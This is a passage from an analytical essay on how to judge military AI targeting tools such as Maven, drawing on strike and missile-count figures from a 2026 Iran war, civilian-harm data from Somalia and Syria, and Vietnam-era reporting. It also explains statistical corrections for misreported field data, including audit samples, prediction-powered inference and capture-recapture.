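Users of these systems have a reasonable case for speed. A mobile missile launcher can drive away soon after a drone spots it, so a staff that needs an hour to approve a strike will miss launchers that a faster staff would hit. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, said in March that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely done what their designers programmed them to do. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* credits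 AI with speeding up the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, but adds that analysts must know when to question the AI.

Strikes per day is a sensible measure for software meant to speed up planning. But to credit the software, an evaluator would also need to know how many strikes the same staff could have planned without it, and Central Command has not published such a comparison. The first day is also a poor test of speed, because commanders probably chose many of that day's targets before the war, when they had more time.

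The published totals don't all count the same thing either. *U.S. can only confirm about a third of Iran's missile arsenal destroyed* (Stewart, Ali and colleagues, Reuters, 2026) puts the American total at more than 10,000 targets by 25 March, or about 400 a day. To reach Newsweek's 13,000 by the one-month mark, American forces would have had to hit about 1,000 a day for the next three days. The 13,000 may include Israeli strikes or be from a later date. *Disruption, Change, and Opportunity in the Central Region*, Cooper's (2026) written statement to the Senate, gives "over 13,500 strikes" in 38 days, but a single target, such as a bunker, may need several strikes.

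The same statement divides part of the total by purpose:

| Aimed at | Strikes | Share of 13,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Command and control | More than 2,000 | 15% |
| Weapons factories | More than 1,450 | 11% |
| Drone units and storage | About 800 | 6% |
| Naval mines | More than 700 | 5% |
| Ballistic missile storage and systems | More than 450 | 3% |

Only about one strike in 30 targeted missile storage and systems, although Iran's missiles were among the main reasons for the war. The total number of strikes could have doubled without any more on those targets.

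Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory". He said that commanders use the targeting systems mainly to generate as many potential targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether more strikes will win the war.

This criticism applies more to the leaders than to the software. A program that finds launchers has done its job when it finds them, even if the president chose the wrong war aims. But software that makes one kind of action much easier can still influence strategy, because commanders may do more of it. In July, according to Axios, Cooper told Washington that his list of targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted." Such a list includes only targets the Americans know about and think worth hitting, so it can run out while the enemy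 still has missiles.

### How many missiles Iran had left

The number of surviving missiles comes closer to measuring effect. On 26 March President Donald Trump said that Iran had "very few rockets left". The same day, according to the United Arab Emirates, Iran fired 15 ballistic missiles at that country alone. The next day Stewart and colleagues, citing five people familiar with the intelligence, reported that US intelligence could confirm the destruction of only about a third of Iran's missiles and that bombing had probably damaged, destroyed or buried another third.

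A less favourable estimate followed in May. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times, describes classified assessments from early that month that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its pre-war missiles and about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers. It could again use 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes.

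In November, US officials told the Wall Street Journal that they put Iran's arsenal at 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, and that even the lower figure was more than half the pre-war stock, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

| Date of estimate | What officials estimated | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Late March | Missiles certainly destroyed | About a third |
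| Late March | Missiles probably damaged, destroyed or buried | About another third |
| Early May | Missiles Iran had kept | About 70% of pre-war stock |
| November | Missiles Iran had | 1,500–2,500, over half of pre-war stock |

The March and May estimates could both be about right, even though Iran seems to have gone from a third of its missiles to more than two-thirds. If bombing had destroyed a third, two-thirds still existed in March, and half of those may have been under rubble. The Iranians could then have dug out most of the buried ones. Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, a longer version of the New York Times article, supports this reading. It reports that in April US officials already thought Iran might regain as much as 70 per cent of its arsenal.

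The Pentagon had made this outcome more likely by trying to seal the entrances at many underground sites instead of destroying what was inside. It had few bunker-busting bombs and wanted to save some for a possible war with China or North Korea. Footage would have shown a collapsed tunnel mouth, and an analyst could honestly have recorded a successful strike, though the Iranians might have been driving launchers out again a few weeks later.

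That first assessment would have been accurate as a training label on the day it was made, but misleading by May. It would be useful to a planner only if it stated when someone last looked at the damage and whether the enemy had repaired it since.

The November figure is even harder to use as a verdict on the bombing, because the arsenal had changed for other reasons:

missiles now = missiles before the war − destroyed − fired + built + bought

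Iran probably added Russian-made weapons to its arsenal during an eight-week truce, according to intelligence assessments described in Bloomberg's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026). By November it could build about 50 ballistic missiles a month. The size of its arsenal in November therefore isn't enough to tell whether the March strikes worked, since Iran could have replaced missiles that were destroyed or fired ones that survived.

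### Figures that don't fit together

An evaluator can test the estimates against a number from another source. Cooper states that American and partner air defences intercepted more than 1,500 ballistic missiles during the operation. Iran must have fired at least that many. If it still had 70 per cent of its stock in early May, the 1,500 were part of the missing 30 per cent, so

pre-war stock ≥ 1,500 / 0.30 = 5,000

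The real stock would have been larger still if bombing had destroyed any missiles. But if 1,500 missiles were more than half the pre-war stock, as officials said in November, that stock was below 3,000. The two results can't both be right if all the figures count the same kind of missile.

The estimates may differ because one includes short-range missiles that another leaves out. Iran could also have restocked before the May assessment, or two air defence batteries might have claimed the same interception. The simplest explanation is that nobody knew how many missiles Iran had to begin with. Stewart and colleagues report estimates ranging from 2,500, by Israel's military, to around 6,000, by some analysts, so a third of the arsenal could be anywhere from about 830 to 2,000 missiles. One senior US official told them, "I don't know if we'll ever have an accurate number". Jim Lamson, a former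 CIA analyst of Iran's military, said that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

Iran kept enough missiles to go on firing them, so the claims that almost nothing was left were false. The percentages are much less certain. They come from unnamed officials describing secret documents, and some of those officials may have wanted to embarrass the administration or discourage another round of strikes. But several news organisations obtained similar figures, and the May assessments drew on satellite images and other surveillance rather than on the pilots' claims.

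### The official reply

The White House and the Pentagon answered the May report without offering a figure of their own. A White House spokesperson said anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or a mouthpiece for the Revolutionary Guard. The acting Pentagon press secretary criticised the press.

Cooper gave a fuller answer two days later, when Senator Richard Blumenthal asked him whether Iran still had 70 to 75 per cent of its missiles and launchers (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command*, 2026). Cooper replied that the published numbers he had seen "are not accurate", and declined to give others because the assessments were classified. Blumenthal said that most of what Cooper had just told senators in a closed session should also be public.

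Cooper also argued that a count of missiles misses the point because Iran's command system was shattered and its factories couldn't replace what it fired. This is a serious objection, since a launcher whose crew gets no orders is less dangerous than the inventory suggests. He supported it with evidence about what Iran was doing, which is more informative than the number of bombs dropped on it. He wrote in his statement that Iran's air force used to fly 30 to 100 flights a day and now flew none. At the hearing he said that a ship passing through the Strait of Hormuz had typically met 20 to 40 Iranian fast boats, but lately met two or three.

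Even these measures can mislead, because an enemy that isn't acting may be unable to act or may be waiting. Representative Seth Moulton, a former Marine, thought Iran would be smart to hold some of its weapons back. Most of the fast boats were gone, but the strait had not returned to normal. Cooper said Iran's ability to stop shipping was much reduced "but their voice is very loud", and that merchant companies and insurers heard the threats. If the aim was to get tankers moving, the number of tankers passing each day would have been a better measure than the number of fast boats.

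The official figure for damage to Iran's arms industry changed in a single day. According to the written statement, American forces had "damaged or destroyed" more than 85 per cent of the industry that made Iran's missiles, drones and ships. In his opening remarks, Cooper said that 90 per cent of the industrial base was "destroyed". A few minutes later he said that it was "degraded by 90 percent", with about 10 per cent left. The committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, then asked about "this 10 percent of drones left", as though the figure referred to the drones themselves. Cooper did not correct him and went on to discuss how advanced the drones had become.

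This can happen without anyone being dishonest. A factory with a hole in its roof counts as damaged, but it may be working again within weeks. Anyone who took the 10 per cent from the chairman's question would have been looking at the wrong quantity. Later Western intelligence assessments, described in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes*, suggested that Iran had preserved key weapons factories.

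### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports 156 civilians killed, 120 of them children, while Klare reports more than 170 dead, mostly students.

The strike almost certainly happened and killed a great many children. The New York Times cited US officials who said an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible, but the US government has not officially acknowledged this. Media reports also blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By late November the Pentagon had not released its findings, so nobody outside it could check how an old record came to be used or what the warnings contained.

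AI's role in the strike is the least known part. Maven helped to select targets for the campaign, so it may well have processed the record that led to the strike on the school. But the public accounts do not establish whether the software proposed the site, ranked it after people had already listed it, or only displayed it. Newsweek called the strike "AI-linked", which could mean any of these.

If old intelligence was the cause, the fault differs from inflated reporting. An observer may have described a building correctly, and its use may have changed later. Tracing the record back would lead to an honest report, and two analysts reading the same file would agree. To catch the error, someone has to notice the report's date and check the building again.

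The pace of strikes matters here in two ways. The expected number of strikes on sites that are no longer military is

targets × share of records out of date × share of those that reviewers miss

Suppose that 1 per cent of sites change their use each year and that the records are five years old. About 4.9 per cent of the records are then wrong, or 49 in a list of 1,000 targets. If reviewers catch nine in ten of these errors, about five wrong strikes go ahead. Suppose planners then double the list to 2,000 targets, and the reviewers, with less time for each, miss three in ten errors. Wrong strikes rise almost sixfold, to about 29, while output only doubles. These figures are invented, but they illustrate Feldstein's worry that operators have very little time to check whether a target is legitimate and that "mistakes will be made."

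People make such mistakes without AI too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that simply copies current military tasks can speed up that error. Software designed to flag old records or signs of children at a site could also help, but Lewis says militaries rarely ask for such features and so don't get them.

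### A correct detection and a disputed strike

Counting correct detections is a more demanding test than counting strikes, and developers can run it before a system reaches a war, but it can still miss the harm a strike causes. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, describes a case from October 2019, when American special forces were raiding the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance was trained on the compound. Maven's image recognition picked out a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

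A man named Barakat later told the American broadcaster NPR that he and two friends had been in the vehicle, on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm. It opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

A test of vehicle detection would have counted the software's result as correct, because it found a vehicle that people had missed. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was in deciding who was inside, which the detector had not been built to do. Developers who took their labels from the military's own conclusions might also record the footage as a successful attack on the enemy.

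### Somalia before and after Maven

A group of strikes should be more informative than a single one. Shabibi cites the journalist Katrina Manson's reporting that Maven's image recognition arrived in Somalia in December 2017, at an airbase used by American special forces. Airwars had tracked alleged American strikes in the country since 2007, so it could compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), which summarizes the investigation published by The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from those figures.

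| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but much of the rise corresponds to the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and about 19 more deaths per strike.

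Neither part can be attributed to Maven. Shortly before the software arrived, Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, strikes there had to meet a standard of "near certainty". Looser rules could lead commanders to approve more strikes and to accept more doubtful ones, which is the pattern in the table. A comparison of the years before and after therefore measures the combined effect of the new rules, the software and everything else that changed in the war.

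To separate them, a researcher would need to compare strikes under the new rules that used Maven with strikes under the same rules that did not. The Pentagon keeps secret how many strikes Maven's algorithms assisted. The Intercept concluded that it was "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions.

The increase could also be due to chance. The rate rose from about nine in 64 strikes (one in seven) to about 31 in 153 (one in five). If the underlying rate had not changed, a gap at least that wide would still appear more than a quarter of the time. Airwars' death counts are also minimums, and they depend on reports from places where few outsiders go. If those reports became more complete after 2017, better recording could explain some of the increase.

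The Intercept version of Shabibi (2026), *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a narrower claim than its title might suggest. The Somali figures support that conclusion. They provide no evidence that the software protected civilians, though even more might have died without it. They also concern an early image-recognition program, so they would be weak evidence about the Maven Smart System of 2026 even if the rules had stayed the same.

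### Who can check the results

Comparisons like Airwars' are easier when the military publishes its own assessment of each strike, because researchers can then see where the two records disagree. That has become harder in Somalia. In *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*, a news item for Antiwar.com, DeCamp (2026) reports that US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The command still announces its strikes, and its count for 2026 had reached at least 104 by the end of November. An evaluator can therefore use official figures to calculate how often the command bombs Somalia, but not to find out whom the strikes killed.

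The military still admits some civilian deaths. In a report that Congress requires, the Pentagon accepted that two attacks in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). Airwars had already documented that campaign strike by strike. The admission came more than a year after planners could first have learned from some of the events it covered, and the press obtained it through a leak before the report was available online.

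The Pentagon's inspector general published a first report on the Iran war in September. According to Associated Press' *US watchdog tallies Iran war's hit to weapons stockpiles, military bases* (2026), the report found that Iranian strikes had damaged or destroyed hundreds of structures at American bases in eight countries, and that the United States had lost as many as 30 Reaper drones, at about $30 million each. The findings that the Associated Press describes concern American losses, costs and supplies, not whether Central Command's claims about damage to Iran were correct. Inspectors can't count ruined buildings in person in Iran, as they can at American bases.

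The report also found "strategic inventory shortfalls" in advanced weapons, although the Pentagon denies that it is short of munitions. The New York Times reported that American forces had fired more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, roughly ten times what the Pentagon buys in a year. A tally of strikes doesn't account for the munitions used, so two staffs that each hit 300 targets in a day would look equally good even if one had used up missiles that would take years to replace.

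Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a person or a machine makes the decision. For Maven, such a check would start from a record of every target the software proposed, including those that commanders rejected. For each target, the record would show how old the underlying intelligence was and what a person did to confirm it. Someone outside the targeting staff would then establish what stood at the site, who died there, and whether the damage still mattered a month later. If the software's part in each strike were also recorded, a researcher could compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules, which nobody can do for Somalia.

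## Correcting the data and deciding what it may be used for

An evaluator can often correct an overall rate without knowing which reports are false, if he knows how often units misreport. The best way to find out is to have people with no stake in the result independently check a small set of cases, called an audit sample. If nobody can run a proper audit, the evaluator can use weaker corrections, but they depend on assumptions that are harder to test.

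### Correcting a rate with an audit sample

The auditors measure two error rates. The detection rate is the share of real successes that units report as successes, and the false-positive rate is the share of failures that they report as successes. Together these produce the reported rate:

reported rate = true rate × detection rate + (1 − true rate) × false-positive rate

Solving for the true rate gives

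true rate = (reported rate − false-positive rate) / (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from a test that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

In the 1,000 invented engagements, units reported every success and misreported 60 per cent of their failures as successes, so they claimed a success rate of 72 per cent. The corrected rate is (0.72 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60), or 30 per cent, which matches the true rate.

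The auditors have to choose their cases at random. Suppose they visit only safe places, where units misreport 40 per cent of failures. The formula then gives a true success rate of (0.72 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40), or 53 per cent. The evaluator can't detect the bias from this result, because 53 per cent looks as plausible as 30. The misreporting rate elsewhere could be anything from zero to 100 per cent. If half of all failures happen in the safe places, the overall misreporting rate is between 20 and 70 per cent, and the evaluator should report the true success rate as somewhere between 7 and 65 per cent.

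A small random audit can also leave a wide range of possible values for the true success rate. If auditors check 100 failures and find that units misreported 60 of them, the misreporting rate is 60 per cent, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The true success rate would be 44 per cent if the misreporting rate were 50 per cent, but only 7 per cent if it were 70 per cent. The formula magnifies small errors in the audit because it divides by the gap between the two rates, which is only 0.4 here.

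Auditors can get a more precise estimate by sampling the reports they want to correct. Suppose they already know that units never report a success as a failure. They check 100 randomly chosen reports of success and find that 42 are accurate. Multiplying the reported success rate, 0.72, by 0.42 gives a true rate of 30 per cent, with a margin of error of about 7 points. But the 42 per cent depends on how often units succeed, so reusing it in another season is risky. If the true success rate rose to 50 per cent the next season and the misreporting rate stayed at 60 per cent, units would report an 80 per cent success rate. Multiplying that by 0.42 would give about 34 per cent, while the original formula would give the correct 50 per cent.

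The evaluator also can't use one error rate for every unit. Battalions A and B both succeeded in 30 per cent of their engagements, but A reported 51 per cent and B reported 93 per cent. If the evaluator applies the average misreporting rate of 60 per cent to each, B's corrected success rate is 83 per cent and A's is minus 23 per cent. If the evaluator instead uses each battalion's own misreporting rate, 30 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B, the corrected success rate is 30 per cent for both.

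An audit is difficult because someone has to inspect the site in person, sometimes under fire, before the evidence disappears. It also fails if the auditors get their answers from the people they are checking. An inspector who asked the district chief about a hamlet's safety would have repeated the adviser's mistake. Even a perfect audit corrects only the rate, so the evaluator learns that 420 of the 720 reported successes were false, but not which ones.

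### Using a model to stretch a small audit

Prediction-powered inference, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines a model's output on many cases with a small number of checked ones. For an average, it works like this:

1. A model classifies every case, including those nobody has checked.
2. Auditors check a random sample.
3. The evaluator calculates how far the model was off, on average, in the sample.
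4. He adds that correction to the model's average for all the cases.

estimate = average model output + average of (checked result − model output) in the sample

Suppose a model examines photographs of 10,000 strike sites and classifies half of the targets as destroyed. Auditors check 200 of the sites and find that the model classified 27 surviving targets as destroyed and 3 destroyed targets as intact. It therefore overcounted by 24 in 200, or 12 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 50 to 38 per cent.

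The auditors could have estimated 38 per cent from their 200 sites alone, but with a margin of about 7 points. Adding the model reduces the margin to about 5 points, as if they had checked some 335 sites. If the model had disagreed with the auditors at 80 sites instead of 30, with the same average error, the margin would be about 9 points, wider than with no model at all. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving less weight to a model that predicts poorly.

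The method works even if the model is biased, because the auditors measure the bias on a sample of sites. They must choose those sites at random and judge them correctly, and the developers must not have trained the model on them. A model trained on the audited sites will match the auditors' judgments better there than elsewhere, so the correction will be too small.

Field reports can take the place of the model's output. In the 1,000 engagements, the reported success rate is 72 per cent, 42 points above the real rate, and subtracting that gap gives the correct figure of 30 per cent. But if the auditors stay in safe places, where units succeed just as often and misreport 40 per cent of failures, they will find a gap of only 28 points and estimate the real rate at 44 per cent.

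### Estimating what two lists both missed

Audits of existing reports can't find events that nobody reported. If two separate lists cover the same kind of event, the overlap between them can indicate how many events both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations.

Suppose a hospital lists 200 people killed in a district, and interviewers who visit families list 150. Sixty names are on both lists. The hospital therefore recorded 60 of the interviewers' 150, or 40 per cent. If it also recorded 40 per cent of all deaths, the total is 200 / 0.4, or 500. In general,

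total = (number on list 1 × number on list 2) / number on both

The lists contain 290 different names, so the estimate implies 210 deaths that neither recorded. It depends on several assumptions:

- Being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. If the interviewers find families through the hospital, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.
- Everyone has the same chance of being on at least one of the lists. Suppose 250 people die near a town, where each list records 60 per cent of deaths, and 250 die in remote villages, where each records 20 per cent. Both lists then have 200 names, 100 of them shared, and the estimate is 400 instead of 500. Separate estimates for the two areas would give the right total.
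- Analysts match the names correctly. If they recognise only 40 of the 60 shared names in the hospital example, the estimate rises from 500 to 750.
- The lists cover the same area and period, and contain no invented names.

A third list helps an evaluator test whether the other two are independent, but adding more lists will not reveal people who had no chance of being on any of them.

The method is much cheaper than visiting every site, since the lists may already exist, but it needs records of individuals. It would have been little use for the body count, because units reported numbers of dead without names, or for the truck claims, because nobody recorded the identity of each truck. The CIA and MACV had separate estimates of enemy strength, but both relied on captured documents, so agreement between them would not have shown that either was complete.

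### Changing what reporters gain from honesty

The remaining fixes change the reporting itself, so they can improve future reports but can't correct old ones. Pool and colleagues recommended several such changes in their 1968 study of the hamlet ratings but did not test them.

**Marking a changed opinion.** An adviser who took over a district might think his predecessor had rated a hamlet too generously and lower it from B to C. In Saigon this would look as though the government had lost ground. Pool and colleagues proposed that advisers put an asterisk beside a rating if their opinion had changed but the hamlet had not.

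Half of the advisers in the sample changed some of their predecessors' ratings in their first month. After MACV revised the system in May 1967, between 68 and 91 per cent of advisers, depending on the region, changed ratings in June, up from 30 to 70 per cent in the previous months. Many of the June changes probably came from the new rules, but without asterisks to mark them, an analyst can't separate them from real changes in the hamlets. A modern database could easily have separate codes for a changed situation, a changed opinion and a changed rule, though the codes would fail if reporters chose the wrong one to avoid questions.

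**Keeping the ratings out of officers' evaluations.** Pool and colleagues feared that superiors would judge advisers by their hamlets' grades, partly because MACV had given province officers no common standard for evaluating advisers. They wanted MACV to issue its own criteria and have province staff visit the districts regularly. In Blanken and Lepore's terms, this would let headquarters keep the information in the ratings while reducing their effect on advisers' incentives.

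**Rewarding candour.** The new criteria were to "emphasize candor and accuracy in reporting rather than progress". These qualities are hard to judge for a superior who doesn't know the truth, because an honest report of failure may look the same as a lazy one. Random audits would help, because the superior could then judge an adviser by how closely his reports matched what the audits found, whether the news was good or bad.

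The Army could send the opposite message through its promotions. Askonas (2017) notes in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V* that Abrams later promoted Julian Ewell, who had commanded the division in Operation Speedy Express, and gave him a higher command despite the anger of pacification officials. The essay also points to the length of tours. A field commander usually had six or twelve months, which was too short to build up a local government but long enough to raise his body count. Rewarding candour would not have removed that reason to neglect slower work.

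Pool and colleagues wanted senior officers to stress accuracy without seeming to demand progress, and thought advisers should not have to justify changed ratings to their superiors. This would protect advisers who report bad news, but give evaluators less evidence about why a rating changed. Advisers should therefore still record their reasons, even if they don't have to defend them.

**Less frequent reporting.** Of the 40 advisers, 21 wanted to report quarterly, and many said this would let them do more than a superficial job. Pool and colleagues recommended keeping the monthly report because it kept advisers' attention on pacification. Advisers who preferred monthly reports agreed with the analysts slightly more often, in 10 of 12 districts compared with 10 of 16. This is weak evidence for monthly reporting, because the groups are small and conscientious advisers may have liked the report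 more.

Afghanistan provides a stronger argument for requesting information less often. *Learning from the Struggle to Assess Counterinsurgency and Stabilization Operations in Afghanistan* (White, 2017) describes headquarters overwhelming field staff with requests for information. In many cases the staff made up results to "satisfy the beast". Headquarters would lose some detail by making fewer requests, but that detail may have been invented.

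Good designs can also fail because organisations don't follow them. Thousands of people in Afghanistan learned to use a framework that began with four questions for villagers, including what the village's most important problems were and who could solve them. Many users thought it was helpful, but White found that none of the new assessment frameworks there had been implemented as designed. He blames an unclear mission, separate chains of command and staff turnover more than the frameworks themselves.

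### Whether flawed numbers are worth collecting

Askonas makes a good case that the body count was useful information. MACV collected more than 180 different measures, and Westmoreland knew that the body count had faults. Askonas thinks the headquarters estimate was probably within 15 or 20 per cent of the real losses. He adds that artillery and bombing caused the largest share of the counted deaths, and that assessments of those strikes were more careful than those of small patrols. He thinks the count did its damage in the field, where superiors judged officers by it. He argues that the count would have remained useful if MACV could have counted the dead secretly.

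The estimate of 15 or 20 per cent is less certain than it sounds, because Vietnam's post-war casualty figures are rough. O'Mera's account of radar echoes reported as 12 dead also shows that at least one brigade could be careless in its artillery claims. Still, Askonas is right that a number can be useful at headquarters but harmful when it becomes a target for battalions. An article in Small Wars Journal even urged commanders in Afghanistan to adopt something like the Hamlet Evaluation System, because their own measures gave them a false picture of the campaign.

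Ben Connable, an analyst at the research organisation RAND and a former Marine officer, argued against such systems in a 2012 monograph on Vietnam and Afghanistan. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, *Embracing the Fog of War* (2012), he found that the combined figures were often inaccurate and misleading. A counterinsurgency consists of many local struggles, so Connable thinks a central staff that adds up their scores loses the context needed to understand any of them. He proposed "contextual assessment" instead. A review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, also titled *Embracing the Fog of War*, lists three steps at which he thinks central scoring goes wrong: choosing what to count, counting it accurately and consistently, and interpreting the result.

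Better audits would help with accuracy, but not much with interpretation. The reviewer describes two hamlets with identical figures that both then suffer more roadside bombs. The bombs may be a retreating enemy's last effort in one hamlet and a sign that insurgents are moving into the other. Both counts could be correct, yet adding them together would hide the difference. Similarly, White argues that incident counts may fall because insurgents have left an area for their own reasons or because American patrols have moved to places without insurgents.

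Officers can exaggerate progress in written local assessments as well as in scores, and auditors will find the written assessments harder to check than counts. A minister responsible for the whole country also needs some way to compare its parts. Connable's argument is stronger against a single national score that replaces local knowledge than against numbers that an analyst reads alongside that knowledge.

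Political scientists later used the hamlet ratings to answer a narrower question, whether bombing helped or hurt the government's control of hamlets. In *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*, Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) grouped more than 10,000 hamlets by who controlled them in July 1969. They then noted which ones had an air strike within two kilometres in September and compared who controlled them in December.

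| Control in July | What they measured in December | Not bombed | Bombed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate insurgent control | Share now contested or under government control | 50% | 39% |
| Full insurgent control | Share still under full insurgent control | 51% | 74% |

Bombed hamlets might have been harder for the government to control even before the bombing, so Kocher and colleagues adjusted for the level of insurgent control in the surrounding district and tried several other statistical methods. Bombing still shifted control towards the Vietcong. The effect was stronger when they counted only strikes within 1.5 kilometres of a hamlet and weaker when they extended the distance to 2.5 kilometres, as one would expect if the bombing caused the shift.

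They give three reasons for trusting the result despite the ratings' reputation. They compared hamlets with one another and made no claim about how many the government really controlled. Different agencies collected the bombing data and the ratings, so nobody could easily have shaped both to fit. And the findings made the people who collected the data look bad. Kocher and colleagues add that general inflation of the ratings would tend to hide an effect of bombing, not create one.

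Their comparison would still be biased if advisers rated bombed hamlets differently from others in the same condition. They might, for example, have assumed that a bombed hamlet must be full of guerrillas. Using bombing data collected by another agency doesn't remove this possible bias. However, Dell and Querubin reached the same conclusion by a different method and did not rely on the advisers alone. Together, the two studies are strong evidence that the bombing backfired.

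The ratings also helped researchers test another common measure of conflict, the location of violent events. Kalyvas and Kocher (2009), in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, used them to study where each side killed civilians. The insurgents mostly killed selected individuals in places where they were the stronger side but lacked full control. Government and American forces used indiscriminate violence mainly in the places the insurgents controlled most firmly. Because there was less violence in the most contested areas, Kalyvas and Kocher warn about using violent events to show where a conflict is. A commander could have been badly wrong to assume that a quiet hamlet was secure.

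These findings don't refute Connable, because the researchers had years to examine the data and rejected parts of it. Kocher and colleagues did not use the original 1967 ratings because the scoring was too subjective and lacked variables they needed. They also rejected the surviving data for 1972, which were missing for 34 of 44 provinces. An officer in Saigon who had to decide within days whether a hamlet was safe could not use data from a different year instead.

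### Which uses the data can bear

Reports that are good enough for one purpose may be dangerous to use for another. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that commanders decide in advance, based on the risks, when and where to allow a decision support system. An evaluator can set similar conditions for using the data.

| Use | Checks it needs | Refuse the data if |
|---|---|---|
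| National trend | The same definitions and coverage throughout, and random audits at the beginning and end | Rewards, rules or coverage changed and nobody can measure the effect |
| Comparison of units | A separate random audit of each unit, and an allowance for different enemies and terrain | One average error rate has to serve for all of them, or auditors can't reach some units |
| Training labels | A source who saw each event, error rates for each unit and type of case, and a test set that outsiders have checked | Only totals survive, or the only available test is against more reports of the same kind |
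| Choice of a single target | Recent confirmation of that target from an independent source, including who is there now | The case rests on an average, a grade or an old record |

Tracking a **national trend** can tolerate the most error, since a bias that stays constant doesn't affect the change. Audits at the start and end of the period show whether the bias stayed constant. An accurate trend may still have several explanations. During the Iran war, American officials presented a fall in Iranian drone launches as a sign of success. War on the Rocks accepted the fall but pointed out that Iran might have been changing its tactics. An evaluator could approve the launch figures as a record of launches and reject them as a measure of how many drones Iran had left.

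Comparing units takes more work because each unit needs its own audit. If two battalions each succeed about 30 per cent of the time, auditors would have to check roughly 160 engagements in each to measure the difference between them to within 10 points. If they can't check that many, headquarters shouldn't use the reports to rank battalions or decide whose tactics to copy.

**Training labels.** A developer with a limited budget should check the test set first. Checking 500 test cases takes far less work than checking 100,000 training labels, and 500 are enough to measure the accuracy of a model that is right 80 per cent of the time to within about 4 percentage points. The developer can then test whether training on the flawed reports did any harm. An audit can also supply the misreporting rate needed to correct a model's inflated probabilities, using the formula that corrected the 72 per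 cent figure. The correction works only if the misreporting rate is about the same for all the cases the model treats alike. Labels that fail these checks may still be useful for training a model to predict what units will report, as long as nobody presents its output as a prediction of what will happen.

No correction to an average can justify a strike on a particular building. If an audit shows that 98 per cent of the records on a list of 1,000 targets are right, about 20 are wrong, and the audit doesn't identify the ones outside its sample. Analysts can use the records to decide where to look, but someone still has to check each target. Pool and colleagues warned in 1968 that the hamlet ratings were not yet reliable enough for planning "on a hamlet by hamlet basis". Two years later, air planners were considering grades from the revised rating system when they allocated strikes.

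Approval for any of these uses should expire. CSET recommends regularly certifying units that use decision support systems and keeping a record of system flaws and users' mistakes. Field data should also be audited again after any change in what reporters gain, what the categories mean or where the reports come from. For example, when Ukraine raised the value of killing a soldier from 2 points to 6, an error rate measured before the change might no longer have applied.
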